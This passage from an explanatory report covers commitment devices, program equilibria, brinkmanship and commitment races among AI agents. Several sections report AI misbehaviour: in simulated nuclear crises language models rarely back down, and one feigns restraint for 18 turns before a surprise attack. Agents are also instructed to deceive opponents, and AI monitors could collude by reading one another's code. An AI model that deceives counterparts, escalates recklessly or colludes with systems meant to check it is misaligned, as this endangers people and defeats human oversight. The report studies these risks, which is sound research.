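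Dafoe and colleagues value conditional commitments because they can support the exact promises, or threats, that a joint venture needs. A threat is also a conditional commitment, since the threatener punishes only a target that refuses. Much of a conditional commitment's effect depends on what the agent has bound itself to do if the condition is not met.

### Programs that read each other

Conditional commitments are hard to write when both players move at once, because neither can wait to see what the other does. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. If both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma commit to matching each other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the commitments. If one commits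 to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both commitments.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz avoided this problem by making each player's action depend on the other's program instead of the other's action. Each player submits a program, which reads the other player's code and then picks a move. His example program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The Effective Altruism Foundation writes it out in a few lines in its research agenda.

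If both players submit this program, they both cooperate and get 3 points. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other program defects, so neither player has a reason to switch. This is a program equilibrium, an equilibrium among programs that can read one another's code before acting. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

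Comparing code is fragile, because an extra space in one program makes both defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a more robust program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Nobody can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

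When two DupocBots meet, each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. The argument that both will cooperate uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic that Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. A proof of P would cause both programs to cooperate, which would make P true, and anyone can establish this from the code. Löb's theorem holds that if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate. The limit on proof length complicates the argument, but Duclaux and colleagues report that the result holds when the limit is large enough.

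A program can also run the other program instead of proving things about it. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, discusses one that cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. When two of these meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first, and so on. Each step has a chance ε of ending the chain, always with cooperation, which the earlier programs then copy. With ε at 0.1, the chain has ten steps on average. A player who instead submits a program that always defects gets 5 points a tenth of the time and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1.4, so that player would do better to submit the copying program and get 3.

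Oesterheld showed that these programs also cooperate with proof-based ones, so two developers would not need to agree on a design. Cooperation is harder to achieve in larger groups. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that with three players, each simulated program has two others to simulate. With ε at 0.1, each simulation starts 1.8 more on average, so the number of simulations grows without limit.

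These programs are simple, and their designers wrote them to be understood. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament that was open to any program and gave each one its opponent's source code. Attempts to analyse the code went so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played at random. Even a correct analysis covers only the program, not the machine that acts on its output. The Effective Altruism Foundation gives the example of two robots that play by pressing buttons, where a program might output "cooperate" while its robot presses the other button.

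### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues worked out how much conditional commitments can achieve in any two-player game with finitely many actions. This depends on each player's minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the opponent can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst Row can do to Column is defect, and Column's best response is to defect too, so Column's minmax payoff is 1.

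Conditional commitments can provably support every feasible outcome, including lotteries over the game's outcomes, that gives each player at least its minmax payoff. Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after a similar result about repeated games that many of them knew before anyone published it. Commitment devices can therefore support in a single round every outcome that players could otherwise support only through repeated play.

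In the proof, each player gives its device a proposed deal, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two deals match, the devices add the random numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw an outcome from the deal. Neither player can rig the draw, because one truly random number makes it fair. If the deals don't match, both devices play their fallbacks. Each player chooses the fallback that holds the other to its minmax payoff, so neither can gain by proposing a different deal.

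The lottery matters in games where only one side can win the prize. Kalai and colleagues describe a game in which each player gets 2 points if both fight. If one fights and the other gives up, the fighter gets 10 points and the other gets nothing. The players can commit to a fair lottery over who gives up, which gives each of them 5 points on average. Tennenholtz had proved a narrower theorem for programs that randomise independently, and in a close variant of this game his programs could give each player at most 3.125 points.

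Players may also decline to use a device and play the game as usual, so Kalai and colleagues call the commitments voluntary. But a player who declines still faces the other player's device, which then plays its fallback. That fallback is a punishment the other side has chosen, whereas an agent that refuses to sign one of the previous section's joint contracts gets whatever would have happened without a contract.

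### A lopsided deal in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose A commits to cooperating 40% of the time if B always cooperates, and to defecting otherwise. If B always cooperates, it gets 3 points 40% of the time and nothing the rest of the time, for an average of 1.2. If it does anything else, A defects and B gets at most 1. So B cooperates, and A averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2.

| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
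| No commitment | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A always cooperates if B does | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| A cooperates 40% of the time if B always does | 4.2 | 1.2 | 5.4 |

A's condition is the same in the last two rows, so a rule requiring commitments to be conditional would allow both. A could commit to cooperating even less often, since B will accept any rate of cooperation above one third.

For this deal to be an equilibrium, B must also be ready to defect if A changes its program. Otherwise, A would defect all the time and collect 5. The folk theorem also allows the mirror-image deal, in which B gets 4.2, and every deal in between, but it does not predict which one the players will reach. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller happen to sign the same one. They expect ordinary conversation to help the parties choose. In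 *CoopEval* (2026), which tests language-model agents in social dilemmas, each agent proposes a contract and the group chooses one by approval voting.

If A and B both submit the 40% program, neither program faces an opponent that always cooperates, so both defect and get 1. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) raises a related worry about strategic delegation in bargaining. People can choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely than a human negotiator's, and if everyone sends a stubborn agent, they may lose the gains they were bargaining over.

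### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma flatters conditional commitments

A exploits B in the sense that A keeps almost all the gains, but B still gets 0.2 points more than it would have without any commitments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst one player can do to the other is defect, which it would do anyway, so conditional commitments can't leave anyone worse off than before.

In the threat game, if the threatener is committed to punishing a refusal, the target does best to give in and lose 4 points, so its minmax payoff is −4. Without commitment, the target would get 0.

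| | B in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Target in the threat game |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff without commitment | 1 | 0 |
| Minmax payoff | 1 | −4 |
| Most that conditional commitments can take away | 0 | 4 |

The folk theorem therefore covers successful extortion. The threatener's minmax payoff is 0, since it can always back down, so an outcome of −4 for the target and 4 for the threatener meets the theorem's requirements.

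A regulator could try to rule this out by requiring an agent whose condition is not met to do whatever it would have done without a commitment. This would allow an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma to commit, since it would otherwise defect, but would forbid the threatener's commitment, since it would otherwise back down. The rule would still allow A's 40% deal. It would also allow threats by anyone who gains from punishing, such as a blackmailer with a buyer for the stolen data, and it would forbid a buyer's commitment to retaliate if cheated. Someone would also have to work out what each agent would otherwise have done, which is hard when agents have reasons to lie about it.

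Conditional commitments can also hurt outsiders, as when a shop promises to match any competitor's price, even though the promise sounds like a favour to customers. A rival that cuts its price gains no customers, because the shop's price falls too, so nobody cuts prices. Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that such promises can make the monopoly price every seller's best choice. A rule about joint contracts would not cover these promises, because the shops never sign anything together.

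### When agents have secrets

The folk theorem assumes that both players know all the payoffs. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) drops this assumption and adds the requirement that a deal give no player a reason to act as if its private information were different. This excludes some good deals, as in the earlier example where A did not know whether B would lose 0.1 or 0.4 in a war. If A offers better terms to a B that would lose only 0.1, a B that would lose 0.4 will claim that it would lose 0.1 too.

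*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that can reveal their private information conditionally. It gives conditions under which such agents can reach deals that are efficient given the true facts, without a mediator.

Suppose B in the war example can prove how much a war would cost it, but does so only if A is committed to demanding at most 0.59 from a tough B and 0.8 from a weak one. A then gets 0.695 on average without fighting, instead of 0.65 with an even chance of war. A tough B gets 0.41 instead of 0.4, and a weak B gets 0.2 instead of 0.1. A and both types of B gain, but only because B can prove its cost rather than just state it.

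Zhu and colleagues object that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or even their models' source code, which may be impractical, and that different agents' devices may be incompatible. Agents may also be unwilling to reveal this information.

Two agents that want the same thing can share the information they need through the commitments they choose. Kalai and colleagues imagine a treasure buried at player 1's home, player 2's home or a third place. Each player knows only whether the treasure is at their own home, and both must turn up to dig. Without talking, they can succeed at most two times in three. Suppose each player can instead choose between two commitment devices. The first always sends the player home. The second sends the player to the other's home if the other has chosen the first device, and otherwise to the third place. If each player picks the first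 device when the treasure is at their own home and the second when it isn't, they always meet at the treasure.

If two sides' interests conflict, being easy to read can hurt both. Suppose a buyer values a product at either 6 or 10 points, with equal probability, and must spend 1 point to visit the seller before finding out which. The product costs the seller nothing. A seller who cannot tell the two cases apart does best by charging 6, because a price of 10 would sell only half the time. The buyer then gains 2 points on average, more than the 1 point spent on the visit.

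If the seller can run a copy of the buyer's agent and try different prices on it, the seller will find the most the agent will pay and charge exactly that. The buyer would gain nothing from the purchase and lose the point it spent on the trip, so it stays at home. The seller then earns 0 points instead of 6, and the buyer gets 0 instead of an average of 1. Both would be better off if the seller could commit to not simulating the buyer.

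### Language models in open-source games

Language models can interpret code that a formal proof search could not handle, though they sometimes get it wrong. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini, the most accurate model, was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers removed comments and replaced the strategies' names, and 84.2% of the time when they scrambled every name in the code.

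Newer models may well do better, but the test is easier than what an agent would face in practice. It covers only how a program responds to a partner that never defects. An agent has to predict how the other side's program will respond to its own, and the other side may have written its code to mislead.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. Each agent wrote ten programs, seeing its opponent's latest program before writing the next. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not do much better than them. The cooperative agents lost a few points to the other two types.

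The researchers also simulated a population in which the more successful types of agent became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, players collect coins, and each player has a colour and loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of that colour. Agents that simply maximised their own payoff took over the population in this game.

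It is unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. The programs used their opponents' code most in the first round of writing and much less afterwards, when the agents relied on what had already happened. Each program also played ten rounds of the game, and repetition alone can support cooperation. Lin and colleagues had a model keep rewriting its program in response to the other player's code. The model did well in several coordination games and a foraging task, but the players in those games have little reason to exploit each other.

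Glass did away with code altogether. In his game, each strategy is a short document in ordinary English. One player receives 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all, and a language model makes the choice by reading both players' documents. Because the units are worth less the more of them a player has, being given half is worth about five times what sharing costs. Nine strategies all played one another, including these five:

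| Strategy | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with anyone who would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those who are too generous | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

Conditional strategies beat the two unconditional ones, Generous and Selfish, and Selfish came last. But Cooperation coalition came a close second while taking from four strategies that shared with it, including Generous. When Glass simulated strong competition between the strategies, about 80% of starting populations ended up with Mirror, Cooperation coalition and another conditional strategy, and Generous died out. In the rest, Chivalry survived and protected Generous. Here too, conditional strategies kept out players that always took, but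 they also allowed some exploitation of players that always gave.

Two Mirrors could consistently either share with each other or take from each other, and the language model judging them happened to choose sharing. Glass notes that this choice comes from the judge, not from the strategies. A population in which everyone always takes is still an equilibrium. The ranking covers only nine strategies, and adding a tenth might change it.

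Real agents will often have only partial information about one another. Duclaux and colleagues simulated programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with incomplete information about their opponents, and found that more transparency led to more cooperation. They consider this a risk because AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work could use the same transparency to collude.

None of these experiments shows how readable strategies would affect threats. A player could hurt the other only by defecting, taking the money or grabbing the other's coins, all of which a selfish player would do anyway. This makes conditional commitments look better than they are, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

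### Committing first on a blockchain

Program equilibrium also assumes that both players submit their programs before either can react. But with smart contracts, users usually send their commitments to a public ledger one at a time, and someone decides the order in which they take effect. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, most of whom worked for blockchain organisations, argue in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) that research on cooperative AI has paid too little attention to how people use their power over this order when real money is at stake.

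Suppose a trader's program commits to buying a token for up to $105 when the market price is $100. A block producer, who orders transactions, can see this commitment before it takes effect. The producer can test what the program will do, buy the token for $100, and sell it to the trader for $105. This is called front-running. An auctioneer can also exploit knowing what a buyer will pay if the winner pays the second-highest bid. After seeing bids of $100 and $60, the auctioneer can add a fake bid of $99 and collect $99 instead of $60.

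The 40% deal becomes much more likely if A can commit first. If A's contract is on the ledger and nobody can change it, B can only choose between getting 1.2 points and getting at most 1. The player who commits first gets 4.2 points and the other gets 1.2, so each would give up as many as 3 points to be first. Much of what they give up could go to whoever controls the order.

Sun and colleagues expect AI agents to compete to dictate contracts, because the party that does so can keep nearly all the gains. They suggest that an agent might flood the network so that its rivals' commitments never arrive, or bribe the intermediary that handles them. They say most working systems rely on catching and penalising cheats, which does not deter someone who can win far more than the penalty. They mention incidents in which people lost $20 million this way. Cryptographic proofs could show that an agent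 ran the program it claimed to run, but in 2023 these proofs made even a small language model like GPT-2 run 10 to 20 times slower.

Hiding commitments would stop others from front-running them, but conditional commitments work only if the programs can read each other. As a partial solution, each player could submit its program sealed and open it once all the programs have arrived, so that neither side could tailor its program to the other's. Kalai and colleagues note that standard cryptography can seal a player's choice this way. But a sealed exchange would not protect B if A had already bound itself, publicly and irreversibly, to the 40% program.

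## Brinkmanship and automated threats

The threatener in the threat game loses only 1 point by punishing a refusal, so a small fine for backing down makes its threat credible. Carrying out some threats, such as starting a nuclear war, would hurt the threatener so badly that no fine could make it do so on purpose. Schelling argued that such a threat can still work if the threatener creates a risk of disaster that nobody fully controls. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance".

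His simplest example has two people in a rowing boat. If one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both," the other won't believe it. But if the first person starts rocking the boat, it might tip over whether or not anyone wants it to, and the other has a reason to row.

The threatener has to create this risk by doing something. A government could, for example, send troops into a disputed area, where a misunderstood order or a panicking officer might start a war. It cannot announce that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. Keeping the enemy guessing about whether the government will choose war is less effective, because the enemy can infer that the government would rather not fight when the time comes.

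Brinkmanship means pressing a demand by raising a shared risk of disaster. Schelling pictured the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, rather than a cliff edge. Someone who walks down it roped to an opponent may slip and drag them both down.

### How much risk a side will bear

Suppose a side loses 4 points if it concedes and 100 if disaster occurs. If it holds out, it faces a probability r of disaster and otherwise loses nothing, so its expected loss is 100r. Conceding is the better choice once r exceeds 4%, so a threatener only has to create a risk slightly above that.

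Schelling's general formula for this limit is 1/(1 + X), where X is how much worse disaster is than conceding, divided by how much better getting away with it is than conceding. Here disaster is 96 points worse and getting away with it is 4 points better, so X is 24 and the limit is 1/25.

A small risk is also safer for the threatener, which makes many more threats worth making. Suppose the threatener gains 4 points if the target concedes and loses 100 in a disaster, and the target refuses with probability P for reasons the threatener can't foresee. Threatening certain disaster is worth 4(1 − P) − 100P, or 4 − 104P, which is positive only if fewer than one in 26 targets refuse. Threatening a 4% risk is worth about 4 − 8P, which is positive if fewer than half refuse. If one in ten refuses, the threatener loses 6.4 points on average with the first threat and gains 3.2 with the second.

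### How two sides can bid their way to disaster

In a crisis, both sides can hold out, which raises the risk of disaster. Suppose each side loses 4 points by conceding and 100 in a disaster, and the risk of disaster, r, is 1% in the first round, 2% in the second and 3% in the third. A side can concede now, or hold out for one more round and then concede if the other side hasn't. If the other side concedes during that round with probability q, holding out has an expected loss of 100r + 4(1 − r)(1 − q). The side holds out if this is less than 4, the loss from conceding now.

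| Round | Risk in this round | How likely the other side must be to give in | Total risk so far if both hold out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Over 24% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2% | Over 49% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 3% | Over 74% | 5.9% |

If two sides hold out for three rounds, they run a total risk of 5.9%, which neither would have accepted at the start. Holding out for one more round can still look sensible each time, because the earlier risks have passed and each side thinks the other is about to give in.

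A side that would lose 8 points by conceding will accept a risk of up to 8%, so it should win if the other side knows this. But both sides have a reason to exaggerate what they would lose by conceding, just as states have a reason to bluff before a war. A side can also accept more risk if it would lose less in a disaster. For example, a company that can lose only what it owns may risk a much larger loss that would fall mostly on other people.

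Schelling imagined a black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if it lands on a certain number. The Americans can't switch the box off, and it keeps running until the Soviet Union meets America's demands. If the daily risk is 1%, the chance of war reaches 9.6% after ten days and passes 50% after 69 days. The box could start the war while the Soviets are complying, so the daily risk has to be small enough for the Americans to accept.

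A threat meant to stop someone from acting can avoid some of this danger, because the punishment starts only if they act. Forcing someone to act often requires starting the punishment and continuing until they comply. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes, therefore recommends using threats to deter an action and promises to bring one about.

### What automation changes

Schelling noted that an automatic mechanism might make brinkmanship less risky, because an opponent gains nothing by testing the nerve of someone who cannot stop the mechanism. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them. Hammond and colleagues point out that this gives the threatener a reason to take control away from people who might relent.

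Those people can also catch mistakes. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, waited for other evidence instead of passing the warning up the chain of command, and none came. The system had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missiles. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, but an automatic system would have waited for other evidence only if its designers had programmed it to.

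Automation also leaves less time to correct a mistake. If each round of bidding carried a 1% risk of disaster, disaster would be more likely than not within 69 rounds. Governments may take days to respond to each other, but software agents could complete all 69 rounds in seconds, before anyone noticed the dispute. Hammond and colleagues add that commitments by a few agents could trigger commitments by others across a network.

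They also expect AI-controlled weapons to make threats with complicated demands more credible. An army can threaten to respond if anyone crosses a border, but an AI system might monitor a hundred conditions on troop movements, trade and research. More conditions mean more chances for error. If the system has a 0.1% chance of misreading each condition on a given day, and the errors are independent, it will misread at least one on about 9.5% of days.

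### Ransomware and threats in bulk

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files so that a criminal can demand payment to unlock them. Like the blackmailer with stolen data, the criminal can make a credible threat but can't credibly promise to restore the files after being paid. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect ransomware to work better if criminals can commit to restoring the files.

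Suppose a ransomware victim's files are worth 10 points to them. A victim who thinks there is an even chance of getting the files back after paying will pay at most 5. If a program is certain to release the files once the payment arrives, the victim will pay up to 10. The more credible promise helps a victim whose files are already locked, but it also makes locking other people's files more profitable.

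AI agents could also make each extortion attempt cheaper, and Hammond and colleagues mention automated blackmail campaigns as one possible misuse. If an attack costs the criminal 1 point and the ransom is 5, the criminal breaks even when one victim in five pays. If automation cuts the cost to 0.01 and a credible promise raises the ransom to 10, the criminal breaks even when one in a thousand pays. A criminal could then profit even if almost everyone ignored the threats, and the victims who ignored them would still lose their files.

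### Perimeter and Patriot

Hammond and colleagues give two military examples of the dangers of automation. The first is Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union put into service in 1985 to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. Its sensors monitored for the light, tremors, radiation and pressure of nuclear explosions, and the system could transmit launch orders to the missile forces.

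Hammond and colleagues describe Perimeter as automated and largely irrevocable. But according to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), which they cite, Soviet planners considered a system that needed no people and instead built one that left the final step to a few officers in a deep bunker. Those officers were to act only if the leadership had activated the system beforehand, contact with the leadership had been lost, and the sensors had detected nuclear explosions. Outsiders can't confirm how much of this is still true of the Russian system.

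Perimeter is also an odd example of a credible commitment, because the Soviet government did not announce it, and a threat cannot deter an enemy that does not know about it. It may still have helped, because leaders who trust that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

In the second example, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both crew members. Hammond and colleagues say the operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it. The British military inquiry described a more active role for the operators, finding that they fired in self-defence after the system mistook the aircraft for an incoming missile. The inquiry also judged that the system would probably have corrected its classification if they had waited.

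The Patriot case shows that a person who can stop a machine might not do so when the machine indicates an attack and there is a minute to decide. The case provides little evidence about brinkmanship, because the battery was not making a threat.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how language models make such decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) describes two early war-game studies from 2024. In one, Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented countries, and most of the models escalated, in rare cases to nuclear war. In the other, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

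Payne's study let the models respond to each other over many turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then privately chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention.

The models rarely backed down. They de-escalated in response to only 25% of their opponents' nuclear-level moves, based on the 268 moves for which Payne could observe a response. The rate was 18% for moves at the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight actions, out of 30, that involved some concession. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

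GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game, it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, then launched a large nuclear attack just before the deadline. Claude kept its word 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but usually went further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved. Both patterns support Leskelä's warning that good behaviour when the stakes are low is weak evidence of how an agent will behave when they are high.

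The rules of the game explain some of this. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright. A model that conceded would usually lose ground, and the game offered no compromise that left both sides better off than fighting. Threats to destroy cities also counted for less until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded using one. Payne found that threats worked mainly when the threatener had already shown it would follow through, but that result was partly due to the scoring.

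The game also had its own version of Schelling's black box. Each nuclear-level move had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident. Twice, GPT-5.2 chose a severe action short of all-out nuclear war, and an accident turned it into all-out war. In one case, it had described its strikes as "strictly limited". Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

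A critical post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counted 46 accidents across the 21 games and objected that some of Payne's totals mix them with the models' own choices. The objection is fair if the totals are used to measure the models' preferences. But in brinkmanship the accidents are part of the danger, because the models kept making moves that could trigger them. A commentary in War on the Rocks called the design innovative and noted that Payne had described the results more carefully than most headlines did.

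Payne also suggests that a conflict can move faster when both sides find each other highly credible, because two copies of Claude believed each other's threats and finished their game in seven turns. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, and their game lasted 40 turns. Each pair played only one game, so the difference may be due to the models or to chance. No model could bind itself to a threat, so the study cannot show whether a commitment device would have made opponents back down more often.

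Jensen and colleagues ran a simpler test, giving each of eight models a written crisis and a choice of five responses. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and almost all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to use the weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers. These rates are much lower than in Payne's games, but the models in this test were not competing against an opponent or for territory.

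Their answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, shuffling the order of the options, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the escalation prompts. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the prompt said that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? (2026)* found that some models recommended a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

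This instability makes a language model a poor device for an ordinary threat, because the target can't be sure what will trigger it. A threat that relies on one leaves something to chance, but the threatener doesn't know the odds either. Newer models may behave differently, and no model in these studies controlled real weapons or faced real losses. The studies suggest that a model's restraint in one test may not carry over to another, but they are less useful for estimating how often a deployed system would start a war.

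### The case for deterrence

Defenders of credible threats can reply that the threat of retaliation has prevented attacks. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although nuclear powers have faced each other in many crises. Schelling thought China or the Soviet Union might have held back over the island of Quemoy partly because they feared a small war would grow into a large one. An article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, recommends using the same element of chance to deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan.

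The long peace is weaker evidence for nuclear deterrence than it seems. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the world would still have had a 45% chance of getting through 80 years without one. Payne similarly suggests that the moral taboo on nuclear weapons may look strong only because no crisis has yet been severe enough to break it. It is also hard to know how many attacks the threat of retaliation prevented, since a country that didn't attack may never have planned to.

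Historians also disagree about how easily leaders lose control. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, a discussion among security scholars, notes that Schelling's strategy assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war, and cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's warning against reasoning about this possibility too abstractly. If leaders can nearly always stop a crisis in time, brinkmanship is safer than Schelling thought but also a weaker threat.

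Even if retaliation deters attacks, it need not be automatic. Britain, for example, leaves its submarine commanders sealed instructions for what to do if an attack destroys the government. Automating the response would make sense only if it prevented more wars than it started. If automation cut the yearly chance of an attack from 0.5% to 0.2%, a yearly chance above 0.3% that a false alarm would trigger retaliation would outweigh the benefit. A government might have no way to measure a risk that small before relying on the system.

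## Races to commit first

In a game of Chicken, a driver who throws out the steering wheel wins only if the other driver can still steer. If both can throw out their wheels, each wants to do it first, and both may do it before either notices what the other has done. This is a commitment race, in which each party gains by committing first and so commits too early. It can end in a collision, where honouring both commitments causes the crash that both parties wanted to avoid.

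### When both drivers can throw out the wheel

Suppose the two drivers decide at the same moment whether to throw out their steering wheels, and each then sees what the other did. A driver who kept the wheel swerves if the other driver no longer can. If both kept their wheels, both swerve.

| | Column keeps the wheel | Column throws it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Row keeps the wheel** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
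| **Row throws it out** | 8, 2 | −20, −20 |

This game has two equilibria in which one driver commits and the other does not. Nobody crashes in either, but each driver prefers a different one.

The game also has a symmetric equilibrium, in which each driver commits with the same probability p. Keeping the wheel is then worth 5(1 − p) + 2p, or 5 − 3p, and throwing it out is worth 8(1 − p) − 20p, or 8 − 28p. A driver will leave the choice to chance only if the two are equal, which happens when p = 0.12. The drivers then crash 1.44% of the time, and each expects 4.64 points, compared with 5 if neither could commit. Each driver loses 0.36 points on average when both have a device, although either would gain 3 from having the only one.

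That comparison assumes that two drivers who can still steer will both swerve. Even without commitment devices, though, drivers might gamble on going straight. If each did so with the same 12% probability, each would again have an expected payoff of 4.64. So the devices make the drivers worse off here only if both would otherwise have swerved.

### Why a worse crash can look safer

If a crash costs each driver 200 points instead of 20, the drivers in the symmetric equilibrium commit much less often.

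| Loss from a crash | Chance that each commits | Chance of a crash | Each driver expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 1.44% | 4.64 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 0.02% | 4.96 |

Crashes now happen about once in 4,700 games, and the expected loss from having the devices falls from 0.36 to 0.04 points. But this improvement requires both drivers to know how bad a crash would be and how likely the other is to commit. If both underestimated the damage and kept committing 12% of the time, each would expect only 2.05 points.

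Overconfidence is worse. Suppose each driver thinks the other is only 1% likely to commit, because a crash would be so terrible. Throwing out the wheel then seems to be worth 5.92 points (0.99 × 8 − 0.01 × 200), compared with 4.97 for keeping it, so both drivers throw out their wheels and are certain to crash.

### Committing before thinking

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that advanced AI systems might fall into this trap, and that the race could push them to commit before thinking carefully. His argument concerns agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences and do not care how a situation came about. He called such agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless doing so would damage their reputation too much. When two of them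 meet, the one that commits first can largely control the other.

For agents like these, learning about the other side can be harmful. Column swerves if it sees that Row has no steering wheel. If Column had thrown out its own wheel before looking, and Row had looked before acting, Row would have swerved instead. So the outcome depends on whether an agent learns of the other's commitment before making its own, not on clock time. An agent that can predict another's behaviour might therefore lose the race before the two meet.

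More thought would help both agents avoid a bad commitment, but an agent that thinks while the other commits loses an advantage. For example, suppose each agent either commits immediately or thinks first. If both think first, they agree on a fair deal worth 5 points each. If only one commits immediately, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both commit immediately, their commitments are compatible 90% of the time and each agent gets 5, but the other 10% of the time they conflict and each gets −20, for an average of 2.5 each.

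| | Column thinks first | Column commits at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Row thinks first** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **Row commits at once** | 8, 2 | 2.5, 2.5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent does better by committing at once, whatever the other does, so both rush and they collide 10% of the time. Agents have the same incentive to rush whenever the chance that two hasty commitments collide is below 12%. Hasty commitments can therefore cause more collisions when they are unlikely to clash than when they are certain to, because agents hold back when a clash is certain.

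In Kokotajlo's example of a collision, two well-meaning AI systems have each committed to punishing bullies, but they use different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain from any deal.

These standards can conflict. Suppose A and B are dividing 10 units of computing time. Each unit is worth 1 point, but B can use only 5 of them. The Nash solution gives each side 5 units. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 6.67 and B 3.33, so that each gets two thirds of the most it could use. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, each treats the other's demand as bullying, and both carry out their punishments even though the two solutions differ by only 1.67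 points for each side.

Kokotajlo described his claims as strong but weakly held. He was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem, but he thought the stakes justified much more work on preventing them.

### What bargaining theory adds

Economists studied a related problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Schelling described how commitments could lead to deadlock, and Crawford (1982) turned the idea into a formal model in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*. Dutta (2011) gives a simplified version in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*.

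Two bargainers announce at the same time what share of a pie they want. If the shares add up to more than the whole pie, each bargainer privately finds out how much it would lose by backing down. With probability q, the loss is greater than the value of the pie, so the bargainer is stuck with its demand. Otherwise it can back down without losing anything. If both are stuck, neither gets any pie.

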